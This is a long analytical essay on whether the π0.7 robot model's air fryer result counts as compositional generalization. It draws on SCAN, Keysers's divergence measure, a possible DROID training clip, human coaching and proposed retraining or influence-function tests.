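In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) built a test called SCAN from simple navigation commands. Its 13 words form 20,910 commands, each with one correct sequence of actions. For "jump left", a network should output a left turn and a jump, and for "jump thrice", three jumps. Lake and Baroni split the commands in several ways, each time training networks on some of the commands and testing them on the rest. The table gives the best network's accuracy for each split.

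| Commands kept for the test | Best accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8 |
| Commands that need more than 22 actions | 20.8 |
| Combinations with "turn left" | 90.3 |
| Combinations with "jump" | 1.2 |

In the "jump" test, the training data included "jump" only by itself, repeated many times, along with every combined command that used the other verbs, such as "run twice" and "walk opposite left". A person who knows what "jump", "run" and "run twice" mean will understand "jump twice" at once, but the networks almost always got it wrong.

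"Turn left" was much easier, although the networks had also seen that command only by itself. Lake and Baroni attribute this to the left turn also occurring in the correct answers to other commands, such as "walk left", which showed the networks how it combines with other actions. The jump action occurred only in the answer to "jump" by itself.

Lake and Baroni concede that the "jump" test may give a network too little evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. They therefore added some combinations with "jump" to the training data. Accuracy on the remaining combinations rose to 38.3% with eight added combinations and 88.4% with 32. The networks learned to combine "jump" with other words gradually, not as if they had found a rule that applies to every verb.

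Researchers disputed how much the test shows. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a response that Baroni co-wrote, argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalization. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), by Lake, Baroni and a colleague, introduced tests in which the networks knew the words better and had to combine them in new ways, such as "jump around right". According to Hupkes and colleagues, these tests gave considerably more evidence of systematic generalization, but *Rearranging the Familiar* still concludes that the networks had not learned to compose. All these networks were small and learned from SCAN alone, and later language models do far better on such tests.

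The difference between "jump" and "turn left" also matters for robots. A robot model whose training data shows air fryers only in web pictures is in roughly the position of a network trained on "jump" only by itself. If the data also includes recordings of robots pulling drawer and oven handles, then the movement for opening the fryer has appeared under other instructions, as the left turn did.

### Five separate abilities

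Hupkes and colleagues argue that researchers disagreed about whether networks are compositional partly because they were testing different things. The paper separates five abilities, and its tests used only strings of symbols. The table adds a kitchen example for each ability.

| Ability | Meaning | Kitchen illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Systematicity | Recombining known parts | Opening an air fryer after opening other appliances and closing air fryers |
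| Productivity | Handling sequences longer than any in training | Completing a chore with more steps than any recorded one |
| Substitutivity | Treating synonyms alike | Doing the same thing for "pull out the basket" and "slide out the basket" |
| Localism | Working out each part by itself before combining the results | Responding to "pick up the potato" in the same way alone and in the middle of a chore |
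| Overgeneralization | Applying a rule even where an exception holds | Pulling on a fryer whose lid lifts up |

Overgeneralization is an error that can show a learner has picked up a rule. A child who says "goed" has probably learned to add "-ed" for the past tense, since nobody taught the child that word.

The networks had to carry out written operations on strings of letters, such as repeating a string or dropping the second of two strings. The best network was a transformer, the type that language models use, and it got 92% of ordinary test items right. For the systematicity test, Hupkes and colleagues removed four pairs of operations from the training data. The network still saw each operation, but never the two in a pair directly next to each other in that order. Its accuracy on items with these pairs was 72%. When it was trained on items with at most eight operations and tested on items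 with nine or more, its accuracy was 50%.

The drop from 92% to 72% surprised the researchers, because they had designed the ordinary items to require recombination. They suggest that the network may have learned common pairs of operations as single units, which works well as long as every pair occurs in training. Similarly, a robot model could learn one long movement instead of two skills if its recordings nearly always show a robot picking an object up and then putting it down.

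The air fryer claim is mainly about systematicity. Productivity may also be involved, since π0.7 completed some short new tasks from a single command but not the longer task of loading the fryer.

### Measuring how new the combinations are

Keysers and colleagues developed a way to measure how well a test isolates recombination. The parts should be about equally common in the training and test data, while the combinations should be as different as possible. In their example, a network trains on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?". It is then tested on "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?", which combine the same parts in new ways.

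To compare two sets of frequencies, they use the Chernoff coefficient:

C_α(P‖Q) = Σ_k p_k^α · q_k^(1−α)

Here p_k is the share of item k in the training data, q_k is its share in the test, and the sum runs over all items. The divergence is 1 minus this coefficient, so it is 0 when the two sets of shares are identical and 1 when training and test have no items in common. Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.5 for parts, so that training and test count equally. They set it to 0.1 for combinations, so that whether a combination occurs in training matters much more than how often it occurs.

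Suppose a robot has to learn nine tasks, each pairing one of three verbs with one of three kitchen objects. The training data contains the same number of examples for each of six tasks, and the other three tasks form the test.

| | Drawer | Microwave | Air fryer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Training | Training | Test |
| Close | Training | Test | Training |
| Wipe | Test | Training | Training |

Each of the six words makes up a sixth of the parts in both the training and test sets. The coefficient for parts is therefore 6 × √(1/6 × 1/6) = 1, and the divergence for parts is 0. No combination occurs in both sets, so every term in the sum for combinations is 0 and the divergence for combinations is 1, which makes this the ideal test.

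Now suppose the test instead consists of all three air fryer tasks, and training covers only the drawer and the microwave. The combinations are still all new, but now the air fryer is new too. The divergence for parts rises to 0.5, far above the limit of 0.02 that Keysers and colleagues allow. If the robot failed, it might be because it could not recombine what it knew or because it had never handled an air fryer.

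A few stray examples in the training data also lower the divergence a lot. If each of the three test tasks in the grid made up 1% of the training data, the divergence for combinations would fall from 1 to about 0.30. Even if each made up only one millionth, it would fall to about 0.72. Keysers and colleagues chose to make the formula this sensitive, so the drop doesn't measure how much a network learns from one example in a million. But it does show why a strict test has to search the training data for rare examples.

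Keysers and colleagues used the measure to divide a set of 239,357 computer-generated questions, mostly about films, which a network had to translate into database queries. When they divided the questions at random, three types of network each got more than 97% right. All three scored below 20% when the training and test questions had a divergence of about 0.7 for combinations and at most 0.02 for parts, even though the networks had trained on about 96,000 questions. Their queries often left out part of the question. For example, when the question was which female Spanish film producer was someone's spouse, the best network's query left out "female".

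The new combinations explained these failures much better than question length did. A follow-up paper, *-CFQ* (2020), calls such tests fair because the individual rules are about as common in training as in the test, and hard because the combinations of rules differ so much.

Researchers can't apply the divergence formula directly to π0.7. Keysers and colleagues generated their questions from 443 rules and recorded which rules each question used, but robot recordings come with no such list. Opening a drawer and opening a microwave could count as one skill or two, since a drawer slides out and a microwave door swings, and the divergence would depend on that choice.

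### Abilities that look similar

Compositional generalization requires more than recognizing a new object. When RT-2 moved a can to a picture of Taylor Swift, it used a familiar movement to reach a face that was not in its robot data.

A robot can also succeed by interpolation, which means finding a response between those in similar episodes. If it has opened a drawer at two heights, it may manage a height in between without recombining any skills. Good results on SCAN's random division also came partly from familiar material. A network trained on 4% of the commands got about 93% of the others right. But Lake and Baroni found that even a training set with 2% of the commands contained all the simple commands in the test, about eight times each on average, so only the way "and" or "after" joined them was new.

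Learning from a few examples is also different from compositional generalization. Li Yuan (2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, reports on GEN-1.5, a robot model from the company Generalist. A person demonstrates a task once with a pair of simple grippers, in 3 to 12 seconds, and the robot then tries the same task with the objects in new positions. The model's parameters do not change. A test of compositional generalization would instead require a task the robot had never seen. The two abilities may still be related, because Generalist says the demonstration is more like a reminder of something the model can almost do already, since a few seconds cannot teach a robot how to grasp.

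Chaining known steps is the hardest of these to tell apart from composition. Suppose a robot has trained on opening this air fryer, putting potatoes in it and closing it, always in separate episodes. If a person then calls out the three steps in order, the robot can finish the task without doing anything new within a step. The person supplies the new sequence, and the robot only has to manage starting each step where the last one ended.

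### Why "learned from two examples" is wrong

Press coverage could easily give readers the mistaken impression that π0.7 learned to load an air fryer from two examples. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* reports that the researchers found only two relevant episodes in the whole training dataset. In one, a different robot pushed an air fryer closed, and in the other, yet another robot put a plastic bottle inside one.

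But neither episode showed a robot doing the whole task, which is to open the fryer, pick up a sweet potato, put it in and close the fryer. In their release announcement, Ai and colleagues give the labels of two episodes that they recorded in a home, each of which covers at most part of the task. One label is "push the frying basket into the airfryer", and the other describes putting the basket on the leftmost side of the counter.

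No one chose these episodes to teach the model about air fryers, either. They were scattered through a very large dataset, and the researchers found them only after a long search to find out how the model could recognize an air fryer. They think the knowledge probably came from both robot episodes and web pictures.

The two descriptions also lead to different predictions. If the model learned the task from two examples, it should lose the ability when trained without them. If it recombined skills from many other tasks, removing the two episodes should do little harm, while removing most of the recordings of robots pulling handles and filling containers should do a lot. The claim of compositional generalization is therefore that a lot of data about other tasks was enough for π0.7 to perform this one, not that the model learns unusually fast from very little data.

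### Combining within a step and across steps

A robot can combine skills within a single step by using a known motion on a new object or with a different body. It can also combine whole steps in a new order.

Opening an unfamiliar air fryer requires the robot to combine what it knows within a single step. It may have learned how to pull from opening drawers and what a fryer looks like from pictures, and it must use both in one movement. Another case is folding a shirt with a robot that has no folding data, where the new element is the robot's body.

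In one way, this is harder than anything in SCAN. The word "jump" means the same action in "jump left" and "jump thrice", so the network only has to put that action in the right place. A robot that reuses a drawer-opening movement on an air fryer also has to adapt it, because the handle has a different shape and height and the basket may need a different amount of force. Critics of compositionality in language similarly argue that an expression's meaning can depend on its surroundings in ways that its parts do not explain.

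Li Yuan describes a demonstration of GEN-1.5 that seems to involve both levels. Researchers taught the robot to sweep toy blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana. The robot laid the banana across the table and swept with it, using a known motion with a new object. When they gave it a dustpan, it followed a different series of steps: it pushed the blocks onto the pan with its other hand, lifted the pan and tipped them into the bowl. The researchers had not taught it to use either object in this task, but the large collection of human movements the model learned from may have included dustpans.

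When a robot generalizes across steps, it recombines complete actions such as opening, picking up, placing and closing. For example, it needs a new order to move food from the microwave to the refrigerator if the recordings show only the reverse. A failure may come from the number of steps rather than their new order. If a robot succeeds at each of four independent steps 90% of the time, it will complete all four only about 66% of the time, even in a familiar order. A fair test would therefore compare new and familiar sequences of the same length.

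The coached air fryer experiment mostly concerns combination within a step, since a person supplied the order.

### "Remixing" and the stricter definition

In their release announcement, Ai and colleagues illustrate compositional generalization with a language model that can translate English into French and write JSON, a standard data format. Such a model can also produce a French translation in JSON. In the technical paper, they concede that π0.7 may succeed mainly by "remixing" skills and behaviours from other situations, but they consider remixing "the essence of compositional generalization".

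Reusing old skills does not count against the model. Keysers and colleagues require every part to be familiar, because a learner that had to invent the parts would be showing a different ability. But their definition also requires evidence that the combination was new. Without it, a model that copied an almost identical episode stored under a different label could appear to have combined several episodes.

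Ai and colleagues reply that this makes little difference in practice, because either way the user can ask for a task without collecting data for it. That is true for someone who only wants to load this air fryer, but the difference matters more to someone who wants to know whether the robot will be able to use the next appliance. A model that recombines skills has a good chance, while one that relied on a hidden match in its training data will probably fail if the data contain no match for the new task.

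The difference also affects how quickly robots might improve. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told the press that once a model starts "remixing things in new ways", its capabilities grow faster than in proportion to its data. For example, 10 verbs and 20 objects make 200 possible tasks. A robot that needs recordings of every task would need ten more sets of recordings for each new object, while one that recombines perfectly could do all ten new tasks after learning to handle the object once. The networks in the "jump" test fell between these extremes. With 16 combinations in the training data, the best one got 77.8% of the others right.

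### Four conditions for the air fryer claim

For the air fryer result to count as compositional generalization, it has to meet four conditions:

1. The parts were in the training data. π0.7 must have learned from other tasks how to pull on a handle, pick up a small object and put it in a container, and it must have seen air fryers somewhere, if only in pictures.
2. The combination was not in the training data. No episode may show a robot loading an air fryer in this way, including under another name or in the course of another chore.
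3. The model did the combining. Whatever the coach contributed, such as the order of the steps, does not count as the model's own generalization.
4. Success extends to many combinations. A single success can mislead, as the "jump" test shows. When Lake and Baroni examined a typical run of a network that averaged 0.08% on that test, they found two combinations that it got right. One was "jump and run opposite right", and anyone who saw only that answer would have thought that the network could combine "jump" with other commands.

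## The air fryer examples in the training data

Two of the four conditions concern π0.7's training data. The data clearly included the separate skills, but it is much less clear that the combination was missing, mainly because of one clip from a public dataset.

Robot recordings include a lot of pulling, grasping and placing. The sample training instructions in the release announcement by Ai and colleagues include "open the drawer" and "close the fridge". A robot that has opened many drawers has practised something close to the first scored step. In another training task, the robot takes food out of a fridge and puts it in a microwave.

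### How many examples there were

Lucy Shi, a researcher at Physical Intelligence, told TechCrunch that it is "very hard to track down where the knowledge is coming from". Published accounts differ on what the company found when it searched the training data for air fryer episodes.

| Account | Robot closing a fryer or moving its basket | Open robot datasets | Video of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release announcement | Two episodes from a home | DROID, no number given | Not mentioned |
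| TechCrunch | One episode | One episode | Not mentioned |
| Technical paper | Not mentioned | Unnamed datasets, no number given | Yes, no number given |

In the technical paper, Ai and colleagues write that their robot data had no episodes of the task, but that similar appliances appeared "in different contexts in human data and external datasets". The Decoder repeats the announcement's count of two episodes but credits it to the paper, whose text contains neither that figure nor the name DROID.

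TechCrunch's total of two is probably too low, since the announcement lists two robot episodes from a home and at least one from DROID. TechCrunch may have counted one example of each kind. The videos of people add an unknown number of examples.

Ai and colleagues describe both home episodes as showing a robot closing an air fryer. One label does mention pushing the basket in, but the other is about putting the basket on the leftmost side of the counter, so the basket had to be out of the fryer. The robot may have pulled it out, in which case the episode also shows a fryer being opened, or a person may have taken it out before the recording began.

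### The DROID clip

DROID is an open collection of robot recordings (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024). Over a year, 50 people at 13 institutions teleoperated robots and recorded about 76,000 successful episodes, or 350 hours, in 564 settings that included offices and homes. Every site used the same equipment: a single Franka Panda arm with seven joints, mounted on a wheeled desk, with two cameras on tripods and a third on the wrist. The operators could make up their own tasks, and crowd workers later wrote up to three descriptions of each episode.

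Physical Intelligence included a DROID clip in its video of related episodes. The Decoder reports that the arm in the clip opens an air fryer drawer and places a bottle inside. The table compares this clip and the home episodes with the four scored steps of the sweet potato task.

| Scored step | DROID clip | Home episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Open the fryer | The arm opens the drawer | Possibly, if the robot took the basket out itself |
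| Pick up the sweet potato | The arm handles a bottle, but the accounts do not describe how it picks it up | No sign of it in the labels |
| Place it in the fryer | The arm puts the bottle inside | No sign of it in the labels |
| Close the fryer | Not mentioned | A robot pushes the basket in |

The related episodes cover opening, placing and closing. The remaining step, picking up a small object, is the most common skill in robot data, so the model hardly needs an air fryer example to learn it. The DROID clip shows opening followed by placing, as the task requires. None of the accounts mentions an episode with all four steps, a sweet potato, or the mobile robot from the experiment.

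The robot's body makes the largest difference. The mobile robot used two six-jointed arms, while the Franka had a single seven-jointed arm. Joint positions recorded on the Franka would be useless as commands for a six-jointed arm. The gripper's path, which DROID also records, could transfer more easily.

The mobile robot also had different camera views because its cameras are on its body and wrists, while two of DROID's three cameras stand beside the arm. The kitchen was new, and a sweet potato probably needs a different grip from a bottle because of its shape.

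### Recall or recombination

The Decoder argues that the clip is structurally very close to the sweet potato task. If that is right, π0.7 had rather little to recombine. It had already learned from a robot opening an air fryer and putting something in it. The task required it to do the same with another object and then push the basket back, and it had an example of that too.

*MaskVLA* (2026) reports that VLAs fine-tuned for tens of thousands of steps on limited data often memorize the recorded movements. But π0.7 learned from a very large and varied dataset, in which this clip was a tiny part, and it could not have succeeded by replaying the Franka's joint movements on a different robot. It could have recalled how the appliance works, for example that the basket slides out by its handle and that things go inside. With a coach naming the steps, that may have been most of what it still needed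 to know about air fryers.

Ai and colleagues reply that the episodes look "quite different" from what the mobile robot does, which is a good answer to the idea that the robot copied a movement. Even if π0.7 relied heavily on the clip, it had to adapt the task to another body, and that is also a new combination of a familiar task and a familiar robot. But it is a smaller achievement than working out how to use a new appliance, which is what most people who watch the video will probably think they are seeing.

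The reply is weaker as evidence that the task was new, because a different kitchen or camera changes almost everything in the picture without changing the task. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), a paper on another robot model, uses a firmer rule based on the motion a task requires. If the training data shows a robot folding a red shirt, folding a black shirt of another size is still a seen task, but folding socks is unseen because the motion is different. Replacing the bottle with a sweet potato seems closer to changing the shirt than to switching to socks, so loading the fryer would probably be a seen task for the Franka. It is harder to say for the mobile robot, because its arms have to move differently.

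The company's other reply, its defence of "remixing", addresses the complaint that π0.7 had practised the individual skills, but not the objection that a single recording, the DROID clip, already contained much of the combination.

The clip also limits how broadly one can read the paper's statement that none of the models had any "action-level data of these particular tasks". The statement can be true if the task is loading a sweet potato, or loading an air fryer with this robot, but it is hard to defend if the task is putting an object in an air fryer, because DROID includes the arm's movements as well as its camera images. It is probably most accurate to say that π0.7 had been trained on large parts of the task performed by other robots, and then did the whole task with a new body, object and kitchen.

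The older models might offer some evidence against recall. If π0.6 also trained on the DROID clip and still did very poorly with a coach, having the clip in the data was not enough for success. Ai and colleagues do not say whether π0.6 trained on the clip.

### Why absence is hard to prove

Ai and colleagues concede that their dataset is too large for them to be sure which tasks are "unseen". They also could not measure how new an instruction was, so they tested how well the model follows instructions by writing deliberately odd ones, such as asking for the object they would use to eat soup.

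The company does not say how it searched for air fryer episodes or how many it might have missed. A search of the labels could easily miss some. Both of the company's own labels spell "airfryer" as one word, so a simple text search for "air fryer" would have found neither. A DROID crowd worker who did not recognize the appliance might have written "black machine" or "drawer". If a robot pushes in a fryer basket while tidying up, the label may be only "clean up the kitchen".

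DROID may well contain more than one air fryer episode. Its operators typically recorded up to 100 episodes in one place before moving on, and their software prompted them with tasks drawn at random from a list they had entered for that place. If "put the bottle in the air fryer" was on the list, it could have come up several times.

Two people can estimate how many episodes they have missed by searching independently and comparing their results. Suppose one finds four episodes, the other finds three, and two of these are the same. The usual estimate of the total is 4 × 3 / 2 = 6. Together they have found five, so about one is probably still missing. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small, and it fails if both people overlook the same kind of label.

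Even a perfect search for air fryers would miss other training examples that teach a robot to use one. In one test by Khazatsky and colleagues, a robot opens a desk drawer, picks up an eraser, puts it in the drawer and closes it. These steps match the four scored steps of the sweet potato task, in the same order, but involve no kitchen appliance. In another test, the robot puts an object on the tray of a toaster oven and closes the oven, which is how the company's bagel task starts. The researchers recorded 50 demonstrations of the drawer task and 150 of the toaster task specifically for these tests, so π0.7's training data may not include them. But such tasks are common in robotics, and π0.7 very likely trained on similar ones.

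Whether the training data lacked the combination depends on how broadly one describes it. The data probably had no examples of a mobile robot loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, but it almost certainly had examples of a robot opening a sliding container and putting something in it. Most of the disagreement about novelty comes from choosing a description between these two in breadth.

π0.7 also trains on recordings of earlier models, so it could otherwise have learned the task from their attempts at the air fryer. Ai and colleagues state in a footnote that, to prevent this, they excluded all autonomous data collected in tests of generalization. This removes the recordings most likely to match the test exactly, but does not affect DROID, the home episodes or the videos of people.

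### Tests that could settle it

Keeping a task out of the training data from the start is easier than proving afterwards that it was never there. *RoboCasa365* (2026), a set of simulated household tasks, deliberately leaves 16 of its 50 target tasks, all multi-step, out of the main training data. *RDT2* (2026) tested real robots on newly bought objects and removed any test instruction that also occurred in training. Its model had learned from people using hand-held grippers and from pictures with text, with no robot data, so every robot body was new to it. It could do simple tasks such as picking up an object, though its success rate was not high.

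The most direct test would be to retrain π0.7 without the DROID clip and every other robot episode that contains an air fryer. A second model, trained with the same number of randomly chosen episodes removed instead, would show how much the scores vary anyway. If only the model without air fryers failed, the company could no longer describe the result as a recombination of skills from unrelated tasks.

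Retraining could not undo the earlier training of Google's Gemma 3 on pictures of air fryers. This matters little for the dispute over the clip, because ordinary pictures don't contain robot movements.

Such a test would be expensive but feasible. Ai and colleagues have already retrained the model without a fifth of its data for another experiment. To have about an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the success rate from 80% to 60%, they would need roughly 80 attempts with each model, which is more than robot researchers often make. The RDT2 developers made 1,000 attempts at a single picking task to check that their success rate was reliable.

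A cheaper approach is to estimate the effect of one episode without retraining. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, do this for robots with influence functions, using the formula

Ψ(ξ) = dJ/dε = −∇J^⊤ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(ξ)

- ξ is one training episode, and ε is a small amount of extra weight on it during training.
- J is the robot's average result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as −1.
- ∇J describes how that result changes as the model's parameters change.
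- ∇ℓ(ξ) describes how the model's error on the episode changes with the same parameters.
- H measures how sharply the overall training error curves, which determines how far the extra weight moves the parameters.

A large positive value means that the robot would do better if the episode counted for more, and would probably do worse without it. To apply this to the air fryer, researchers would coach the robot through many attempts, mark each as a success or a failure, and rank the training episodes by influence. A DROID clip ranked far above the rest would support the near-match objection, while influence spread across thousands of episodes with drawers and containers would favor the company's explanation. The method can underrate episodes that resemble each other, because removing one of three similar clips does little harm while the other two remain.

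Size is the main obstacle. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *ATHENA* that the earlier method worked only for models with about 24 million parameters. π0.7 has about five billion. Their faster version can handle π0, the company's first model. On 50 simulated tasks, it cut the computation from about 8,055 hours on a graphics chip to 26. But those tasks had only about nine hours of demonstrations, and DROID alone is more than 35 times as long. Xu and colleagues also had a different purpose, to choose the most useful demonstrations for fine-tuning. On six real-robot tasks, a model trained on the best two-thirds of the demonstrations succeeded 68% of the time, while one trained on all of them succeeded 60% of the time.

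As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published either kind of test for π0.7. The closest work on other robot models is *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (October 2026), which searched open VLAs for patterns of activity that correspond to particular things, such as the position of the gripper. One pattern corresponded to recovering from a failure. The researchers traced it to less than 1.4% of the DROID data used for fine-tuning, and when they masked that data in training, the robot no longer showed the behaviour.

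This is strong evidence that researchers can trace a robot's behavior to particular recordings and check the result by removing them. But it doesn't settle the air fryer question. Even 1.4% of DROID is as much data as hundreds of episodes, while the dispute about π0.7 is over a handful. The study also removed only fine-tuning data, so the model kept anything it had learned earlier. However, the study used DROID, the dataset that contains the air fryer clip. Researchers could fine-tune an open model on DROID with and without its air fryer episodes and test whether the model can still open the fryer, although the result would not directly show what π0.7 had learned.

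## What the coach supplied and what the model supplied

The third condition for compositional generalization is that the model did the combining. When a person coached π0.7 through loading the air fryer, some of that work was clearly the coach's. A sceptic could argue that all of it was:

1. Opening, picking up, placing and closing are familiar skills, so only their combination is new.
2. A person chose the steps, put them in order and decided when each one began.
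3. π0.7 carried out one short command at a time.
4. The person therefore did the combining.

### What the coach decided

The sceptic describes the coach's role accurately. In the session that Ai and colleagues illustrate, three of the five instructions even specify which hand to use. The coach also controls the timing, because π0.7 keeps working on an instruction until the next one arrives. For another task, putting shirts in a bag, Ai and colleagues describe the switch from one instruction to the next as "timing-sensitive".

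Sergey Levine concedes that the robot needs this help. In the TechCrunch article that BusinessGhana republished, he says, "You can't tell it, 'Hey, go make me some toast'", but that if someone walks the robot through the toaster part by part, it "tends to work pretty well".

This is a little odd, because π0.7's backbone began as a vision-language model, which could probably list the steps for making toast. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, gives two reasons why VLAs still struggle with long tasks: most of their training recordings are short, and training on robot movements often damages the original network's reasoning ability.

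### What was left for the model

Opening this particular fryer was new to π0.7, so the sceptic is wrong that only the order of the steps was new. The coach did not tell π0.7 how to adapt a familiar pulling motion to the fryer, so any combining within a step came from the model.

The more finely the coach divides the task, the less combining of skills the model has to do. A coach who says only "load the air fryer" leaves all of it to the model. One who says "move the left arm forward" and then "close the gripper" is steering the robot by voice. Robots can learn to follow such commands. In *Hi Robot*, Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025) trained an earlier Physical Intelligence system partly on small movements such as "move the right arm to the left".

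Each air fryer instruction covered many movements. At 50 movements a second, a two-minute attempt would contain 6,000 movements, or an average of 1,200 for each of the five instructions. But the coach did split the hardest step, opening the fryer, into grasping and pulling. A robot that has grasped and pulled many handles has more practice with each of those actions than with opening an air fryer.

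The short tasks that π0.7 did from a single command are better evidence of what the model supplies, because nobody divided them into steps. When the robot pressed down the plunger of a French press, the person supplied only the goal. So the model can probably combine skills within a step by itself. It is less clear whether it did so with the air fryer, because the DROID clip may already have contained part of the combination.

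In the version of the experiment with subgoal images, the world model determines what "open" means for this fryer. The company's system as a whole still does the combining, but π0.7 does less of it.

### Why the older models matter

The very poor scores of π0.5 and π0.6 under the same coaching suggest that following the steps is itself an achievement.

Hu and colleagues tested this more directly in simulation. They paired π0.5 with a language-model planner that gave it instructions much as a coach would, and π0.5 succeeded in 73.3% of attempts at three tasks. They then fine-tuned π0.5 on a single instruction, which made it less responsive to other instructions. Its success rate with a planner fell to 32.0%, which suggests that the benefit of coaching depends on how well the model can follow instructions.

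However, a model can follow an instruction without combining skills if it trained on a recording of that very step. The older models' failure shows that the coach did not do everything, but not that π0.7 combined skills.

### From 5% to 95%

The wording of the instructions also mattered. Lucy Shi, *Hi Robot*'s first author, told TechCrunch that an early air fryer experiment had a success rate of 5%. She said the rate jumped to 95% after about half an hour of refining how the task was explained to the model. She blamed the early failures on the team "not being good at prompt engineering."

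The article that BusinessGhana republished does not give the number of attempts or define success. It is also unclear whether the early experiment already used step-by-step coaching. If it used a single command, the improvement may be mostly due to coaching. The 95% success rate is also well above the 60–80% that Ai and colleagues report for unseen tasks, so the air fryer task may have been easier than most of them, or Shi may have counted successes differently.

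Still, such a large change is unlikely to be luck. If the 5% and 95% success rates are exact, they require at least 20 attempts each, with one success before the rewording and 19 after it. Half an hour of rewording also can't teach a robot how to grip a handle. If nothing but the explanation changed, π0.7 must already have been able to make the movements when it was failing 95% of the time. The low score therefore reflected how well the team had explained the task and was a poor measure of what the model could do. Rewording a prompt often improves a language model's results in the same way.

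*AdaHVLA* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful experiment that points to the same conclusion. The researchers had language-model agents rewrite the program that decides which instruction a robot model receives, when the next step begins and what to do after a mistake. The agents learned from attempts at ten simulated tasks at each of two difficulty levels, and the researchers tested the revised program on 40 other tasks at each level. The table gives the success rates for π0.5, whose parameters stayed the same throughout.

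| Guidance for π0.5 | Easier tasks, per cent | Harder tasks, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 6.7 |
| Original program | 25.0 | 10.0 |
| Revised program | 55.8 | 38.3 |

The agents changed more than the wording, so these figures do not isolate the effect of wording. But they show that a robot model can be far more capable than its first test results suggest.

This weakens the comparison with the older models, since π0.5 is one of the two that did badly with the air fryer. A fair comparison would give each model instructions refined for that model, and Ai and colleagues do not say whether they did this. If the coaches refined their wording while watching π0.7, the older models received instructions fitted to a different model. π0.7 would probably still have done better in a fair comparison, since it also followed instructions better in other tests, but the gap might have been smaller.

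### Tuning the words on the test

Refining instructions on the task that will later serve as the test can also make a result look better than it is. Suppose a coach tries ten wordings that each work half the time, and gives each one four attempts. The chance that at least one wording succeeds all four times is

1 − (15/16)¹⁰ ≈ 0.48

So nearly half the time, the coach would find a wording that had succeeded on every attempt but whose true success rate was only 50%. New attempts with the chosen wording would reveal this error, but not whether the wording works on other fryers.

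Reassuringly, the half hour probably left little time to search for a lucky phrase. If each attempt took the full five minutes that such tasks can need, the team could have made only about six. Failed attempts may have been shorter, which would have allowed more.

Tang and colleagues avoided the problem by testing on new tasks. On the easier level, π0.5 succeeded 70% of the time on the ten tasks the agents had learned from and 55.8% of the time on the other 40. Tuning may explain some of this difference, but the ten tasks may also have been easier. In a separate navigation experiment, the practice tasks were much easier from the start. A robot model without guidance completed 30% of them but only 2.5% of the test tasks.

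A similar check for π0.7 would take little effort. The team could settle on the wording with one air fryer and then use the same wording with a different model of fryer in another kitchen. Without such a check, "zero-shot" describes only the robot model, which had no training on the task, because the person giving the instructions had practised.

### Putting a model in the coach's place

π0.7 later loaded the fryer without a coach, but this does not settle who did the combining, because the high-level policy had learned the order of the steps from people. A stricter test would use a planner that had never trained on anyone loading an air fryer. A language model is an obvious candidate, since the web is full of instructions for kitchen appliances.

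SayCan, a Google system from 2022, was an early attempt to use a language model this way. Tang and colleagues describe it as choosing from a fixed set of skills based on the request and what the robot could do. Such a planner can replace the person who works out the order of steps, but it cannot add skills, so even a perfect plan will not help a robot that has no skill for opening an air fryer. Shi and colleagues add that early planners of this kind could make little use of camera images in their reasoning.

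*Hi Robot* replaced the fixed set of skills with commands in ordinary language. A three-billion-parameter vision-language model takes the camera images and the user's request and generates a short command for π0, which produces the movements. It does this every second, or as soon as the user speaks. This lets it respond to corrections such as "that's not trash", which it can interpret only because it sees what the robot is holding.

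Shi and colleagues trained this planner on recordings of people teleoperating robots, divided into skills of one to three seconds. For each skill, another model generated a request that could have led to it. For "pick up KitKat", the request might be "Can you get me something sweet?" The planner learned to turn vague requests into commands that π0 was likely to follow. Shi and colleagues report that this planner did better than general-purpose vision-language models in the same role, which suggests that a planner needs information about both the task and the commands its robot model can carry out.

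Hu and colleagues measured how much a planner adds by testing the same robot model, given the same initial command, with no planner, with a simple planner, and with the best planning set-up they had found. The first three columns of results show percentage success rates in simulation, and the last shows how many pieces of fruit a real two-armed robot put on plates of the matching colour.

| Set-up | Short tasks | Long tasks | Indirect requests | Real robot |
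|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 69.6 | 25.3 | 50.9 | 3 of 15 |
| Simple planner | 69.6 | 40.6 | 66.5 | 9 of 15 |
| Best planner | 78.2 | 67.1 | 80.9 | 12 of 15 |

The simple planner made no difference on short tasks, which had few steps to put in order, but it helped a lot on long ones. A language model can therefore do much of what the air fryer coach did. However, the best set-up had some advantages. In simulation it received exact information about which objects were touching, and it could use a summary of ten earlier attempts at the same task. The summary served much the same purpose as Shi's half hour of rewording.

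In a second set of simulated tasks, a larger planner did not clearly improve results. The success rate was 73.3% with a 32-billion-parameter planner and 76.0% with a four-billion-parameter one. Hu and colleagues caution that larger planners may matter more for unfamiliar equipment, such as a new coffee machine. An air fryer is closer to that case than most of their tabletop tasks are.

### A model that coaches stuck robots

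In *CoachSI*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest to replacing the human coach with a model that has no training for the job. They used two robot models in simulated kitchens. Whenever a robot had made no progress for some time, they saved the state of the simulation and restarted from it six times with each kind of instruction, to compare the effect of the words alone.

With the original command, the robot completed the next step in about 3% of restarts. Telling it the correct next step raised this to about 13%. Paraphrasing the original command made no clear difference, and telling the robot the wrong step made it less likely to finish the task. When an ordinary vision-language model coached the robot using only the camera images, the improvement was 91% as large as with a coach that had perfect knowledge of the scene.

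If the same holds for π0.7, Shi's team probably gained more from changing what they told the robot to do than from finding better synonyms.

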